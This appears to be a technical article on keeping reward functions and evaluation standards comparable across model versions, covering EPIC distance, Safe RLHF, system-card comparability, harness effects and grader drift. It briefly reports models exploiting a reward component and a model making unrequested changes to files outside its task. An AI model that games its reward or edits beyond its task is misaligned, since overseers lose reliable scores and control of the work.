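The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later rewards. When γ = 1, the three moves on a route through states with potentials 0, 2, 5 and 0 add 2, 3 and −5, which sum to zero. Every other route from the same start to an end state with potential 0 also adds zero, so no route gains an advantage. If entering the second state instead earned a plain bonus of 2, the agent could collect it repeatedly by going in and out.

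In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) call two rewards equivalent if positive rescaling and potential-based shaping can turn one into the other. They note that any other added term will produce an entirely different set of best policies for some reward and some environment.

The per-prompt constants that the Bradley-Terry model leaves undetermined are a special case of potential-based reward shaping. If the whole answer counts as one action, the episode starts at prompt x and ends after the answer. If the end state has a potential of zero, shaping subtracts the same amount, Φ(x), from the reward of every answer to that prompt.

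Changing the weights from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7 and 0.3 is generally not an equivalent revision, because it changes the ratio between helpfulness and caution, whereas doubling both weights is equivalent because it keeps that ratio the same.

Doubling every reward score can change the model that training produces. Developers usually add a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. The best policy then multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 1, if one answer scores 0.8 above another, its probability relative to the other's grows by a factor of 2.2. If the scores double, the factor is 5.0. A new reward model that scores on a larger scale will therefore push the model further from its starting point, unless the developer raises β to match.

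### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Inspecting a learned reward model doesn't show whether a new version is equivalent to the old one. The older approach, training an agent on the reward and watching what it does, can miss errors. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent correctly goes to A, so the error doesn't show. If A later becomes unavailable, the agent goes to C, the user's last choice.

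Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that needs no training. The first step removes any shaping by replacing the reward R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where E is an average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. Raising the potential of a state changes the first term and the average by opposite amounts, so the two changes cancel. The second step calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of transitions, and converts it into a distance:

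D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

Correlation ignores the zero point and the unit. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

For a model that answers in one action, the first step essentially subtracts each prompt's average score. Suppose helpfulness and caution are uncorrelated and equally spread around those averages. Changing their weights from 0.5 each to 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for caution produces a reward that has a correlation of 0.93 with the original and a distance of 0.19 from it. If the spread is instead 0.4 for helpfulness and 0.1 for caution, the distance is only 0.07, because caution already had little effect on differences in reward.

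A small distance D limits the harm from using one reward in place of the other. Gleave and colleagues prove that the loss, measured by the first reward, is at most 16·K·‖R‖·D/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. ‖R‖ is the typical size of the first reward, and K is larger when the sample underrepresents the situations that the best policies reach. This limit is loose. With γ = 0.99, D = 0.1, ‖R‖ = 1 and the best possible K of 1, the limit is 160, while the largest possible loss with rewards between −1 and 1 is 200.

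A large EPIC distance between two rewards does not prove that behaviour will differ. For example, if actions have no effect on what happens next, all policies earn the same total under any given reward that depends only on the states reached. EPIC may also evaluate a learned reward on transitions unlike its training data, and *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) warns that the reward's values are inaccurate there. Because EPIC compares rewards, a developer can use it to see that a revision made little meaningful difference to the reward, but not to decide which of two checkpoints is better.

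### One frozen reward model for every checkpoint

The practical remedy is to freeze one reward model and use it to score every checkpoint on the same prompts. The scores' zero point and unit are still arbitrary, but they are the same for all checkpoints.

In *BeaverTails* (2023), Ji, Liu and colleagues used one fixed model of helpfulness and one of harm to score Alpaca-7B, a small language model, before and after safety training. Helpfulness scores rose and harm scores fell. However, the training had used the same scoring models as its targets, and continued training on a frozen reward model can raise its scores without improving the answers. Ji and colleagues also used GPT-4 to compare answers from before and after training. It rated the trained model better in 85.57% of comparisons for helpfulness and 82.57% for harmlessness.

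In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained Alpaca-7B in three successive rounds and changed the reward throughout, which made comparison harder. A reward model scored helpfulness and a cost model scored harm. A multiplier, λ, gave the reward a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and the cost a weight of λ/(1 + λ). At λ = 1 the weights are equal, and at λ = 0.5 they are 0.67 and 0.33. λ rose when the average cost was above a set limit and fell when it was below, so the weights in the total reward changed even within a round.

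The scales could change between rounds too. Dai and colleagues trained new reward and cost models each time, and from the second round they added a penalty on squared scores, which shrinks scores towards zero. They also lowered the limit on average cost from 0 to −3.

The cost model had a more meaningful zero than the reward model because it learned from "safe" and "unsafe" labels as well as comparisons. Its training treats σ(cost) as the probability that an answer is harmful, so a cost of 0 marks the boundary between safe and unsafe, and a cost of −3 means a probability of about 5%. Negative costs therefore indicate safe answers in every round, but the meaning of −3 may still vary between cost models.

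To compare the rounds, Dai and colleagues trained a unified reward model and a unified cost model on balanced data from all three. They used neither to train the language model. Alpaca-7B and the models from the three rounds answered the same prompts, and the unified models scored all the answers. The first two rounds mainly reduced harm, and the third mainly raised helpfulness.

This comparison between rounds is fair but not fully independent, because the unified models were trained on the same pool of human ratings as the training models and may share their errors. The unified reward model matched the human preference in only 73.95% of test pairs, and the unified cost model in only 70.44%.

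The unified reward models, trained on data from every round, had an advantage over a frozen first-round reward model, which had not been trained on the kind of answers that later models wrote. But the unified models could be trained only after the last round, so a developer who uses this method has to keep the earlier checkpoints or their answers for the final reward model to score.

Dai and colleagues also had GPT-4 and human raters compare the models' answers directly. They turned the results into Elo scores, a rating scale on which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. These are the third-round model's leads over Alpaca-7B:

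| Judge | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 244.91 | 268.31 |
| Human raters | 363.86 | 237.98 |

The zero of an Elo scale is also arbitrary, and Dai and colleagues set Alpaca-7B to 1000. Differences in Elo can still be converted to win rates. The third-round model's leads in helpfulness correspond to win rates over Alpaca-7B of about 80% with GPT-4 as judge and 89% with human judges. Human raters also labelled 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% of the third-round model's, a comparison that does not depend on any reward model's scale.

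### Comparisons in recent work

Recent papers on training with several rewards often compare models by accuracy when answers can be checked. Wang, Chen and colleagues, for example, sample 16 answers to each mathematics problem and report the share that are correct. This share means the same thing after the reward weights change.

For open-ended answers, a win rate against fixed references works in much the same way. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues used a separate reward model that was not used in the reinforcement learning. They counted an answer as helpful only if it scored above the 85th percentile of the starting model's answers, and as harmless only if it scored above the 95th. This rule depends only on the order of the scores, so changing their zero point or unit would not change the result.

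Some recent charts still plot a total whose weights change. In *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model on data from the Safe RLHF project and plotted c0 + ξ·c1, where c0 measures lack of helpfulness, c1 measures harm, and the multiplier ξ changes during training. Lower totals are better. The chart suits their aim of showing that the algorithm converges.

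To compare checkpoints, a developer would need to plot c0 and c1 separately, or recalculate every total with the same ξ.

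## What a version of a standard records, and when to issue a new one

A frozen reward model scores every checkpoint on the same scale, but the score also depends on the prompts, the software that runs the model and the number of attempts. If someone changes one of these between two checkpoints without recording it, the developer may wrongly attribute its effect to the new reward weights. Each version of an evaluation standard therefore needs a record detailed enough for another person to run the same test on another model.

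For the developer in the running example, the record might look like this:

| Part of the standard | Version 1 |
|---|---|
| Written policy | Definitions of helpfulness and caution, with the date of the text |
| Items | 400 prompts, with a checksum of the file |
| Prompt | Full text of the system prompt sent before each item |
| Harness | Software release, tools, time and length limits, safeguards on or off |
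| Sampling settings | Temperature (randomness) and reasoning effort |
| Runs | Five per item, averaged |
| Grader | Exact model snapshot and full text of the grading prompt |
| Scoring rule | 0.5 × helpfulness + 0.5 × caution; a missing answer scores 0 |
| Pass mark | Total of at least 0.60, and caution of at least 0.45 |
| Expiry | Results lapse after further training or a change of product |

A checksum is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone edits the file. The pass mark has two parts because a total can hide a loss in one of the scores. The retrained model scores 0.86 for helpfulness and 0.42 for caution. Its total of 0.64 is high enough to pass, but its caution score is too low.

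*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a proposed template for reporting AI evaluations, recommends that evaluators state in advance what would make a result obsolete, such as substantial fine-tuning or use in a new setting. The row on expiry follows this recommendation.

### The written policy and the items

Graders need a definition of harm to decide whether an answer is harmful, and changing the definition can change the scores of the same answers. Developers describe some of these changes in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 introduces a new test of whether models help with influence operations, such as networks of fake online personas. Its criteria count partial help towards a harmful outcome as harmful, even if the model doesn't complete the request. A model that passed a more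 lenient test despite giving partial help would fail this one, even if the model hadn't changed.

A test's name alone is not enough to identify its items. Anthropic corrected every mention of OSWorld, a test of computer use, to "OSWorld-Verified", according to the change log of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. It made a more serious correction to its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5. A chart had shown scores on the public test set of ARC-AGI-1, a collection of grid puzzles, but Anthropic had trained on material from that set and the public training set. It replaced the chart with scores on a semi-private set that it had kept out of training.

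Items can also change without anyone editing them. Toolathlon, a test of office and research tasks that require software tools, draws on live financial data, so the right answer to a question may change from week to week. Anthropic uses a saved snapshot of the data instead.

### The prompt and the harness

A system prompt is a text of standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message. Anthropic measured how often its models avoided helping with harmful requests, first with no system prompt and then with the one used on Claude.ai, its consumer product:

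| Model | No system prompt | Claude.ai system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% |

Opus 5 is safer without the system prompt and Fable 5.1 is safer with it. A developer who tested only the later of two checkpoints with a system prompt could report a gain of several points that training did not cause.

The harness can have an effect of similar size. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic tested both on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 command-line tasks. Mythos 5.1, which has the looser safeguards, scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, a gap of about two standard errors.

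The format of the documents matters even more in OfficeQA Pro, a set of 133 questions about old US Treasury bulletins. Mythos 5 scored 67.1% when Anthropic supplied the documents as extracted text. Fable 5 scored 57.9% when the software company Databricks supplied the same documents as images.

The largest gap comes from ARC-AGI-3, in which a model has to work out how unfamiliar interactive environments behave. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the ARC Prize Foundation on 3 September 2026, gives two scores for the model. Astra scored 62.7% with the Foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context during a long task.

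Both scores are correct, and the 37 points between them come from the harness. The higher one is useful to a customer who will use the model with OpenAI's features. The Foundation treats the lower one as the like-for-like figure, so it should be compared with the 30.16% that Claude Opus 5 scored in July. On that basis Astra leads by 32.5 points, whereas using the 99.9% would give a lead of almost 70. If a developer switched to a more helpful harness in the same month that it revised the reward weights, the change of harness could easily hide a drop in performance caused by the new weights.

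### Sampling settings and the number of runs

Many current models let the user choose how much reasoning they do before answering. More reasoning usually raises scores, but not always. On FrontierCode, a set of 150 programming tasks, Fable 5.1 did best at medium effort, scoring 63.6% on the extended version. At higher settings it made more small, unrequested changes in files outside the task, which the scoring rule counts as failures. The older Fable 5 kept improving as effort rose and reached 64.9%. Fable 5.1 was slightly ahead of Fable 5 at medium effort and behind it at high effort, so their ranking depends on the effort setting.

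OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) therefore shows how scores change across effort levels, whereas the company used to give a single score. A developer who can test at only one level should choose it based on the purpose of the test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) uses the lowest reasoning setting available to users for safety tests, because most use is at that level, and the highest for capability tests.

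Models give different answers when they repeat a task, so evaluators run each item several times and average. The benefit has a limit. If a test has n items and k runs of each, the standard error of the average score is roughly

SE = √((b² + v/k) / n)

where b is the spread between items in how often the model succeeds, and v is the average variance between runs of the same item. Extra runs shrink only v/k. With 70 items, b = 0.4 and v = 0.09, the standard error is 6.0 points with one run and 4.9 with ten, and no number of further runs can bring it below 4.8.

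Anthropic met this limit on Terminal-Bench-Science, which has 70 tasks from scientific research. Its standard errors were 3.5 to 4.5 points, about double those on Terminal-Bench 4.0, despite a similar number of trials. A given model's success rate was either at least 80% or at most 20% on two thirds of the tasks, so most of the uncertainty came from the choice of tasks. This is one more reason to keep the tasks fixed, because much of the variation in difficulty cancels out of the difference between two checkpoints' scores when both attempt the same tasks.

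### The grader, the scoring rule and the pass mark

If the grader is a model, the record has to name the exact snapshot and include the grading prompt. DRACO, a test of research reports, originally used Gemini 3 Pro as its grader, but Google had withdrawn that model, so Anthropic had to use a different one. Because changing the grader can move DRACO scores by 10 to 25 points, Anthropic warns against comparing its results with the published ones.

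A change to the scoring rule can reverse a ranking without changing a single grade. HealthBench grades answers to medical questions against lists of criteria, and long answers have more chances to meet them. OpenAI adjusts for this by subtracting 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000, and adding points at the same rate for shorter answers:

| Model | Raw score | Average length | Adjustment | Adjusted score |
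|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.1 | 2,904 | −5.4 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.2 | 4,222 | −13.3 | 50.9 |

GPT-5.1 is slightly better on the raw score but clearly worse after the adjustment. The ranking also reverses in Anthropic's results on HealthBench Professional, a version for clinicians. Fable 5.1 scores higher than Fable 5 before adjustment (74.2 to 68.9) but lower after it (62.1 to 63.3).

The rule must also cover runs for which the harness produces no record of the model's work. On Toolathlon, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.9% in Anthropic's own tests and 76.2% on the public leaderboard. The leaderboard had 11 such runs out of 324 and counts them as failures. Those runs make up 3.4 percentage points of the score, nearly the whole 3.7-point gap.

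The pass mark strongly affects the success rate when tasks have many criteria. Harvey AI's Legal Agent Benchmark scores each piece of legal work on at least 23 criteria, with a median of 56, and a task counts as a success only if the work meets all of them. Fable 5.1 met 90.81% of the criteria on average but succeeded on only 19.09% of the tasks. If the benchmark's maintainers had allowed one or two missed criteria per task without announcing it, the success rate would probably have risen sharply with no change in the work.

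### What each change requires

Some changes don't affect any scores. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) uses the name "gore" for a category that earlier cards called "violence", and OpenAI says the test is the same. In such cases, the developer only needs to record the old name.

The same card merges two categories, "hate" and "harassment", because their items overlapped, and this does affect scores. Suppose a model is safe on 90% of 300 hate prompts and 80% of 100 harassment prompts. It is then safe on 87.5% of the combined 400. A reader who compares this with last year's 90% for hate will see a fall of 2.5 points, even though the model is just as safe on hate prompts as before. Removing duplicates could change the figure further. OpenAI also gives older models' scores for the merged category, so readers can compare models within the new table.

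How much work a change requires depends on where it comes in the process and on what the developer has saved:

| Change | Work needed to compare old and new models |
|---|---|
| New name for a category | None |
| Merged categories, new scoring rule or new pass mark | Recalculate from the saved grades |
| New grader or grading prompt | Grade the saved answers again |
| Corrected items, new prompt, harness or sampling settings | Run the old models again |
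| A different quality, or mostly new items | Start a new series and run the old models in it |

A developer who saves only the final scores will have to rerun the old models after almost any change. Saving every answer and grade makes the first three kinds of change easy.

Anthropic's use of OSWorld 2.0, a set of 108 long computer tasks, shows how a developer can handle corrected items. The benchmark's makers released a revised set of tasks in August 2026, and Anthropic added its own fixes to the setup and grading scripts. Anthropic then reran Opus 5 and Fable 5 alongside Fable 5.1. With partial credit, Opus 5 scored 75.4%, Fable 5 scored 72.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 77.9%. Anthropic says the new figures replace those in its Opus 5 card and should not be compared directly with results from earlier releases of the tasks.

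A new series is appropriate when the old and new scores no longer measure the same thing. Old scores keep the label of the version that produced them and are not joined to the new ones in a trend line. Anthropic did this with CursorBench, a programming test that the company Cursor runs itself. In its September card, Anthropic gives scores for version 3.2.0 and says they are not comparable with those in earlier cards, which used older versions. Experts also corrected 31 of the 71 problem statements in CritPt, a test of theoretical physics, and Anthropic uses a new name, CritPT-Corrected, for the result.

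The 2026 revision of FrontierMath is close to the boundary between a correction and a new series. Tier 4 of the test, which consists of research-level mathematics problems, launched in July 2025 with 50 problems, and the best model solved about 5% of them. In June 2026, Epoch AI, which maintains the test, published a corrected version with 43 problems in Tier 4, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The update addressed errors in 42% of the problems across all tiers. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the new version.

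A chart that joins 5% to 97.6% mixes progress with corrections to the problems, because a right answer to a faulty problem can be marked wrong. In this case the corrections can't explain most of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty, and the 2025 model would have solved every one of them after correction, it would still have scored below 50%. When two scores are a few points apart, this argument doesn't work, and only rerunning the old model on the corrected problems would show how much of the difference is progress.

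Developers should also test changes they expect to be harmless. Anthropic restricted the websites and software packages available in BioMysteryBench, a test of biological data analysis, and found that the new scores were within the noise of earlier ones. Anthropic also checked its own harness for Toolathlon by replaying runs that the test's makers had published for that purpose.

### Comparability notes in system cards

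OpenAI's notes on comparability became more explicit during 2026. In May, OpenAI said in the GPT-5.5 Instant card that scores for older models might differ slightly from those at launch. In July it added that scores from outside the table "should generally not be considered directly comparable", because policies, graders and datasets change over time. It repeated the warning in August.

The warning protects readers from a false comparison, but they can't tell from it which change affected which score. Scores are also hard to compare because OpenAI tests the latest snapshots of its older models. A model's score can therefore differ between two cards because the test changed, the model changed, or both. To separate these effects, the developer needs the original checkpoint as well as the current one.

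Anthropic describes changes to some of its tests, but not others, in enough detail for readers to judge what the new scores mean. For a test in which an automated attacker tries to get help with hacking, it lists each change: better isolation of the test environment, two tasks removed, seven added, a newer model to detect cheating, and eight runs for every model. It then reran three older models. For its tests of harmful requests, it says only that older models' results differ from those in earlier cards "due to routine evaluation updates".

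Rerunning older models also can't provide a long record if the tests keep changing. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) includes sections on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and BrowseComp, a web research test. The card for Fable 5.1, published less than six weeks later, has no section on either test and adds sections on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science.

Google DeepMind's documents vary widely in how much detail they disclose. Staufer and colleagues rated how fully 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 described nine aspects of an evaluation, from 0 (nothing) to 2 (comprehensive). Four Google DeepMind documents averaged 1.00, 0.67, 0.56 and 1.44, compared with 0.86 for all 20 reports. The ratings measure only disclosure, so a careful evaluation could still score low.

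A complete record may still be of limited use to outsiders. According to *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, other researchers cannot reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest results because these depend on internal harnesses, large computing budgets or settings that the public can't use. Simula found similar limitations in cards from OpenAI and Google, and judged that Anthropic gave more information than either on comparisons between models. A private harness is enough for a developer that only wants to check its own weight revisions, as long as it keeps the harness working, but outsiders have to trust the results.

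### Whether the standard should follow the weights

So far the reasons for changing a standard have come from the test itself, but a revision of the training weights may also be a reason. If the developer gives helpfulness more weight in training because it now cares more about helpfulness, it may want the evaluation standard to give helpfulness more weight too.

In the running example, this means replacing a scoring rule of 0.5 and 0.5 with one of 0.7 and 0.3. There are then two models and two versions of the standard:

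| | Old standard (0.5/0.5) | New standard (0.7/0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| New model | 0.64 | 0.728 |

A report that gives only 0.65 and 0.728 compares figures from different columns. The new formula accounts for 0.06 of the apparent gain of 0.078, and the change in behaviour accounts for the remaining 0.018.

The split depends on the order of the steps. If the developer retrains before changing the formula, the behaviour contributes −0.01 and the formula 0.088. The two estimates of the behaviour's contribution differ by 0.028, because the new formula puts 0.2 more weight on the 0.06 gain in helpfulness and 0.2 less on the 0.08 loss of caution. No single number can describe the effect of retraining, so the developer should report both contributions under each order.

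Many weight revisions give no reason to change the standard. A developer may raise a component's weight because the model has stopped learning from that component, or lower it because the model has found a way to exploit the component. Neither reason involves a change in what the developer wants from the finished model. A standard that copied the weights would keep changing throughout training under Focal Reward, which shifts weight towards whatever has the most room to improve.

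When the aims really have changed, there is still a good case for holding the standard. A standard that follows the weights can approve every step of a decline. Suppose that after the second model, complaints about safety lead the developer to reverse its priorities, and it trains a third:

| Model | Helpfulness | Caution | Score at 0.7/0.3 | Score at 0.3/0.7 | Score at 0.5/0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
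| First | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Second | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.728 | 0.552 | 0.64 |
| Third | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.676 | 0.564 | 0.62 |

The second model beats the first under the weights in use at the time, and the third beats the second under the reversed weights. Each comparison uses one formula for both models, yet the third model is less helpful and less cautious than the first. Scores fall at both steps under the fixed formula in the last column. The developer would also have noticed the problem if the later comparison had included the first model, which scores 0.59 under the reversed weights, against 0.564 for the third.

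Keeping the standard fixed also limits the developer's freedom to choose a formula that favors the new model. A developer who chooses the new formula after seeing both models' scores can turn a loss into a gain, perhaps unintentionally, by giving helpfulness more than four sevenths of the weight. If the formula has to change, the developer should choose the new one before scoring the new model.

Changing a standard can also make earlier predictions impossible to check. OpenAI estimates how often a new model will give disallowed answers by having it respond to past conversations from real users. It published such estimates for GPT-5.5, but by the time it had real data on that model, it had changed the estimation procedure too much to compare the estimates fairly with the data. It says it will prioritize this comparison in future.

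Errors are the first reason to revise a standard, since keeping a mistake makes scores comparable but wrong. The original instructions for BenchCAD, a test in which models write code to reproduce mechanical parts, mislabelled all four camera positions in the pictures. Keeping that typo would have continued to penalise models that relied on the labels. The maintainers have since accepted Anthropic's correction.

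Tests also reach a ceiling where they can't distinguish good models from better ones. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that Epoch declared Tier 4 of FrontierMath saturated after GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem in it that no AI had solved. OpenAI believes that HealthBench is nearing a limit set by noise in the test and recommends HealthBench Professional for measuring further progress.

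Replacing a saturated test with items that an existing model fails can make the next model look better than it is. OpenAI built its current tests of disallowed content around cases that its existing models handled poorly. Suppose two equally safe models each fail on 10% of prompts, independently of each other. On a test made only of the first model's reliable failures, the first model would score 0% and the second about 90%. A developer that chooses hard items this way should draw them from the failures of several models.

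The strongest reason to revise a standard is that it no longer describes what anyone wants. Anthropic says in the card for Claude Sonnet 5 that it updated its tests on tracking and surveillance to keep up with new threats. A model that does well on last year's threats can still do badly on new ones. Likewise, if the developer in the running example has good reason to weight helpfulness at 0.7, the fall from 0.65 to 0.64 is a poor reason to withhold the new model.

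These arguments support using the new standard to decide which model to release, but the developer can still report the old one. OpenAI continues to report every variant of HealthBench alongside the one it recommends, and gives the raw scores next to the adjusted ones. When it set stricter rules for users under 18, OpenAI added a separate set of tests for them and kept its general tests of disallowed content.

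How long to report scores on both versions depends mainly on cost. When only the scoring weights differ, the developer can calculate all four cells from saved scores for helpfulness and caution, and could keep the old column indefinitely. Running old models again can be much more expensive. FrontierSWE v2 has 34 engineering tasks with five runs of each, and the strongest models often work for close to 20 hours on a task, so testing one model can take up to 3,400 hours. For an evaluation this expensive, the developer might run both versions for the first few models after the change, and drop the old one once every model it still needs to compare has a score on the new one.

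## When the grader changes

A developer can keep its own copy of most parts of an evaluation standard, including the test items, prompts, scoring rule and harness. It can't keep a copy of a hosted grader, which another company runs and can update or withdraw. Someone on the developer's team may also edit the grading prompt without thinking of it as a change to the standard. Either kind of change can cause grader drift, a change in the scores a grader gives to the same outputs.

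### Hosted models as graders

*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) defines an LLM judge as a combination of six things: the checkpoint, the template that formats its input, the rubric, the sampling settings, the program that reads its verdict and the system that runs the model. Changing any of the six creates a new judge. Users can't inspect a hosted model's parameters, so its name identifies the judge only as far as they trust the provider.

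Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured how much scores can change when the grader is upgraded. Twelve models graded 977 Brazilian student essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The models included five pairs of an older and a newer model from the same company, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. In all five pairs, the two models differed in severity by more than chance could explain, and the largest difference was 133 points. A school that upgraded its grader between two years could see scores fall by 133 points even if the students' writing stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 4 also became unavailable to Sunkavalli partway through the study, so it graded the Portuguese essays but not a second set in English.

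The usual check on a grader, its correlation with human scores, would not have revealed these differences. All twelve models had similar correlations, between 0.47 and 0.56, yet the harshest and the most lenient were 219 points apart on average. Correlation ignores a constant difference between graders. In the running example, a grader that scored every answer 0.06 lower would reduce the original model's caution score from 0.50 to 0.44, below the pass mark of 0.45, without changing the ranking of the answers.

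### Origin, order and resolution

A constant difference is the easiest kind of grader drift to correct. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, describe a grader with a formula that shows what else can change:

s(x) = g(w·z(x) + b)

Here z(x) is the grader's assessment of answer x on each criterion, w contains the criterion weights, and b is a constant. The function g turns the result into a score, and better results get higher scores.

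In an invented example, a grader assesses three research proposals for soundness and evidence and gives each criterion a weight of 0.5. The last three columns show what happens when b rises by 0.5, when the weights become 0.3 for soundness and 0.7 for evidence, and when g becomes flat:

| Proposal | Soundness | Evidence | Old score | Origin shifts | Order changes | Resolution is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
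| A | 8 | 4 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 5.2 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6 |

When a change of grader shifts only the origin of the scale, the developer can calibrate the two graders as it would two versions of a reward model. It has both graders score the same answers and corrects for the difference with the kind of linking formula described in the next section.

A change in the order in which the grader ranks answers takes more work to correct, because the developer has to rescore the older checkpoints' saved answers with the new grader. Proposal A used to beat C and now loses to it. A and B used to have the same score and now have different ones, so no formula that uses only the old score can produce both new scores. This kind of drift is a weight revision inside the grader that nobody chose or recorded.

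If the new grader gives good and bad answers the same score, neither calibration nor rescoring will help. The developer should hold off on using it or find a prompt with which it works.

Zhang and Yang infer the kind of change from the scores because they can't observe a grader's criterion weights directly. A real upgrade can involve more than one kind of change.

### Three upgrades tested on the same proposals

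To see which changes occur in practice, Zhang and Yang assembled 348 research proposals based on submissions to machine-learning conferences between 2022 and 2026. Human reviewers had already scored the proposals for soundness and identified flaws in them. Zhang and Yang used 48 of them as an anchor set, a fixed group that both versions of a grader score. It had 12 sound proposals, 12 flawed ones and 24 that were not selected for either quality. They used the other 300 to check whether results from the anchor set held more widely.

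The graders were three pairs of open-weight models. Anyone can download and keep such models, so Zhang and Yang could be sure that neither version in a pair changed during the study. They preregistered the study in six stages, fixing the prompts, measures and analysis code for each stage before seeing any of its scores. They later made 17 amendments, each documented before they saw the results it affected.

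The table gives shifts in standard deviations of the scores. Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse:

| | Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Gemma 3 to 4 | Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift on the anchors | 0.31 more lenient | 0.30 stricter | 0.65 more lenient |
| Shift on the pool | 0.33 more lenient | 0.11 stricter | 0.45 more lenient |
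| Agreement in ranking (τ) | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Share of the top 30% replaced | 37% | 39% | 59% |
| Pairs tied under the new version | 18% | 26% | 86% |

The main change in Qwen's scoring was a shift in its zero point. A correction based on 40 proposals from the pool typically removed about three quarters of the average shift. But even a correction based on the whole pool removed less than 8% of the spread in score changes across proposals. Calibration can therefore make Qwen's averages roughly comparable, but not its scores for single proposals.

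Gemma's overall shift is uncertain because the margin of error on the pool includes zero. The average also hides opposite changes. Compared with Gemma 3, Gemma 4 was stricter by 0.80 standard deviations on the third of proposals that reviewers rated lowest, and more lenient by 0.43 on the third they rated highest. A developer who switched to Gemma 4 would probably see a wider gap between a weak checkpoint and a strong one, even if neither checkpoint had changed.

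Mistral 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals in the pool the same score. Its written reasons were still specific to each proposal, and its lists of defects distinguished flawed proposals from sound ones better than Mistral 3.1's did. It failed when turning that assessment into a score. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored part of the spread in scores. On 48 pieces of code, Mistral 3.2 used a normal range of scores but was much more lenient than Mistral 3.1.

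The 59% turnover in Mistral's top 30% overstates the effect of the upgrade. When the old version graded the pool twice, 38% of its top 30% changed. The new version also produced so many ties that the tie-breaking rule determined many of the places. In a later analysis that accounted for variation between repeat gradings, Zhang and Yang attributed 12 points of turnover to the upgrade for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. By that measure, Gemma's upgrade changed the selection most, though its average score had barely moved.

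The newer versions of Qwen and Mistral were more lenient than the older ones, though people often expect a newer grader to be stricter, perhaps because it knows more and notices more flaws. Zhang and Yang also tested the effect of knowledge by giving both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same facts about each proposal. This narrowed the gap between versions by only 0.06 standard deviations, and irrelevant facts had at least as much effect. The supplied facts covered only about 5% of the flaws that reviewers had found, so facts chosen by experts might have a larger effect.

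### An audit of about 200 calls

A developer can look for these failures before a new grader scores anything important. Zhang and Yang propose an audit in which the old and new versions score an anchor set several times, about 200 calls to the models in all. The developer then asks three questions in order and stops at the first yes:

| Question | Yes if | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Has the grader lost resolution? | More than half the scores are the same, or it separates sound from flawed anchors by less than 0.30 standard deviations | Withhold it |
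| Has the order changed? | The versions agree with each other less than either agrees with itself | Rescore, or keep the old grader |
| Has the origin shifted? | The versions disagree on pass or fail for more than 10% of anchors | Calibrate |

They chose the thresholds after seeing much of their data, so the audit's success on the original three pairs is weak evidence. They then froze the limits on separation and on pass-or-fail disagreement and tested them on two pairs of hosted models. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations, and the two disagreed on 12.5% of anchors. The larger of two DeepSeek models was more lenient than the smaller by 0.42 standard deviations, and they disagreed on 16.7%. All four models separated sound from flawed proposals well, so the audit recommended calibration for both pairs.

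For the GPT pair, Zhang and Yang also graded 220 proposals from the pool. The shift on these was 0.73 standard deviations, well above the estimate from the anchors, and disagreement on pass or fail reached 33%. The anchor calibration recommended in the audit reduced that disagreement to 19%. For Gemma, the anchors overestimated the shift, which was almost three times as large on them as on the pool.

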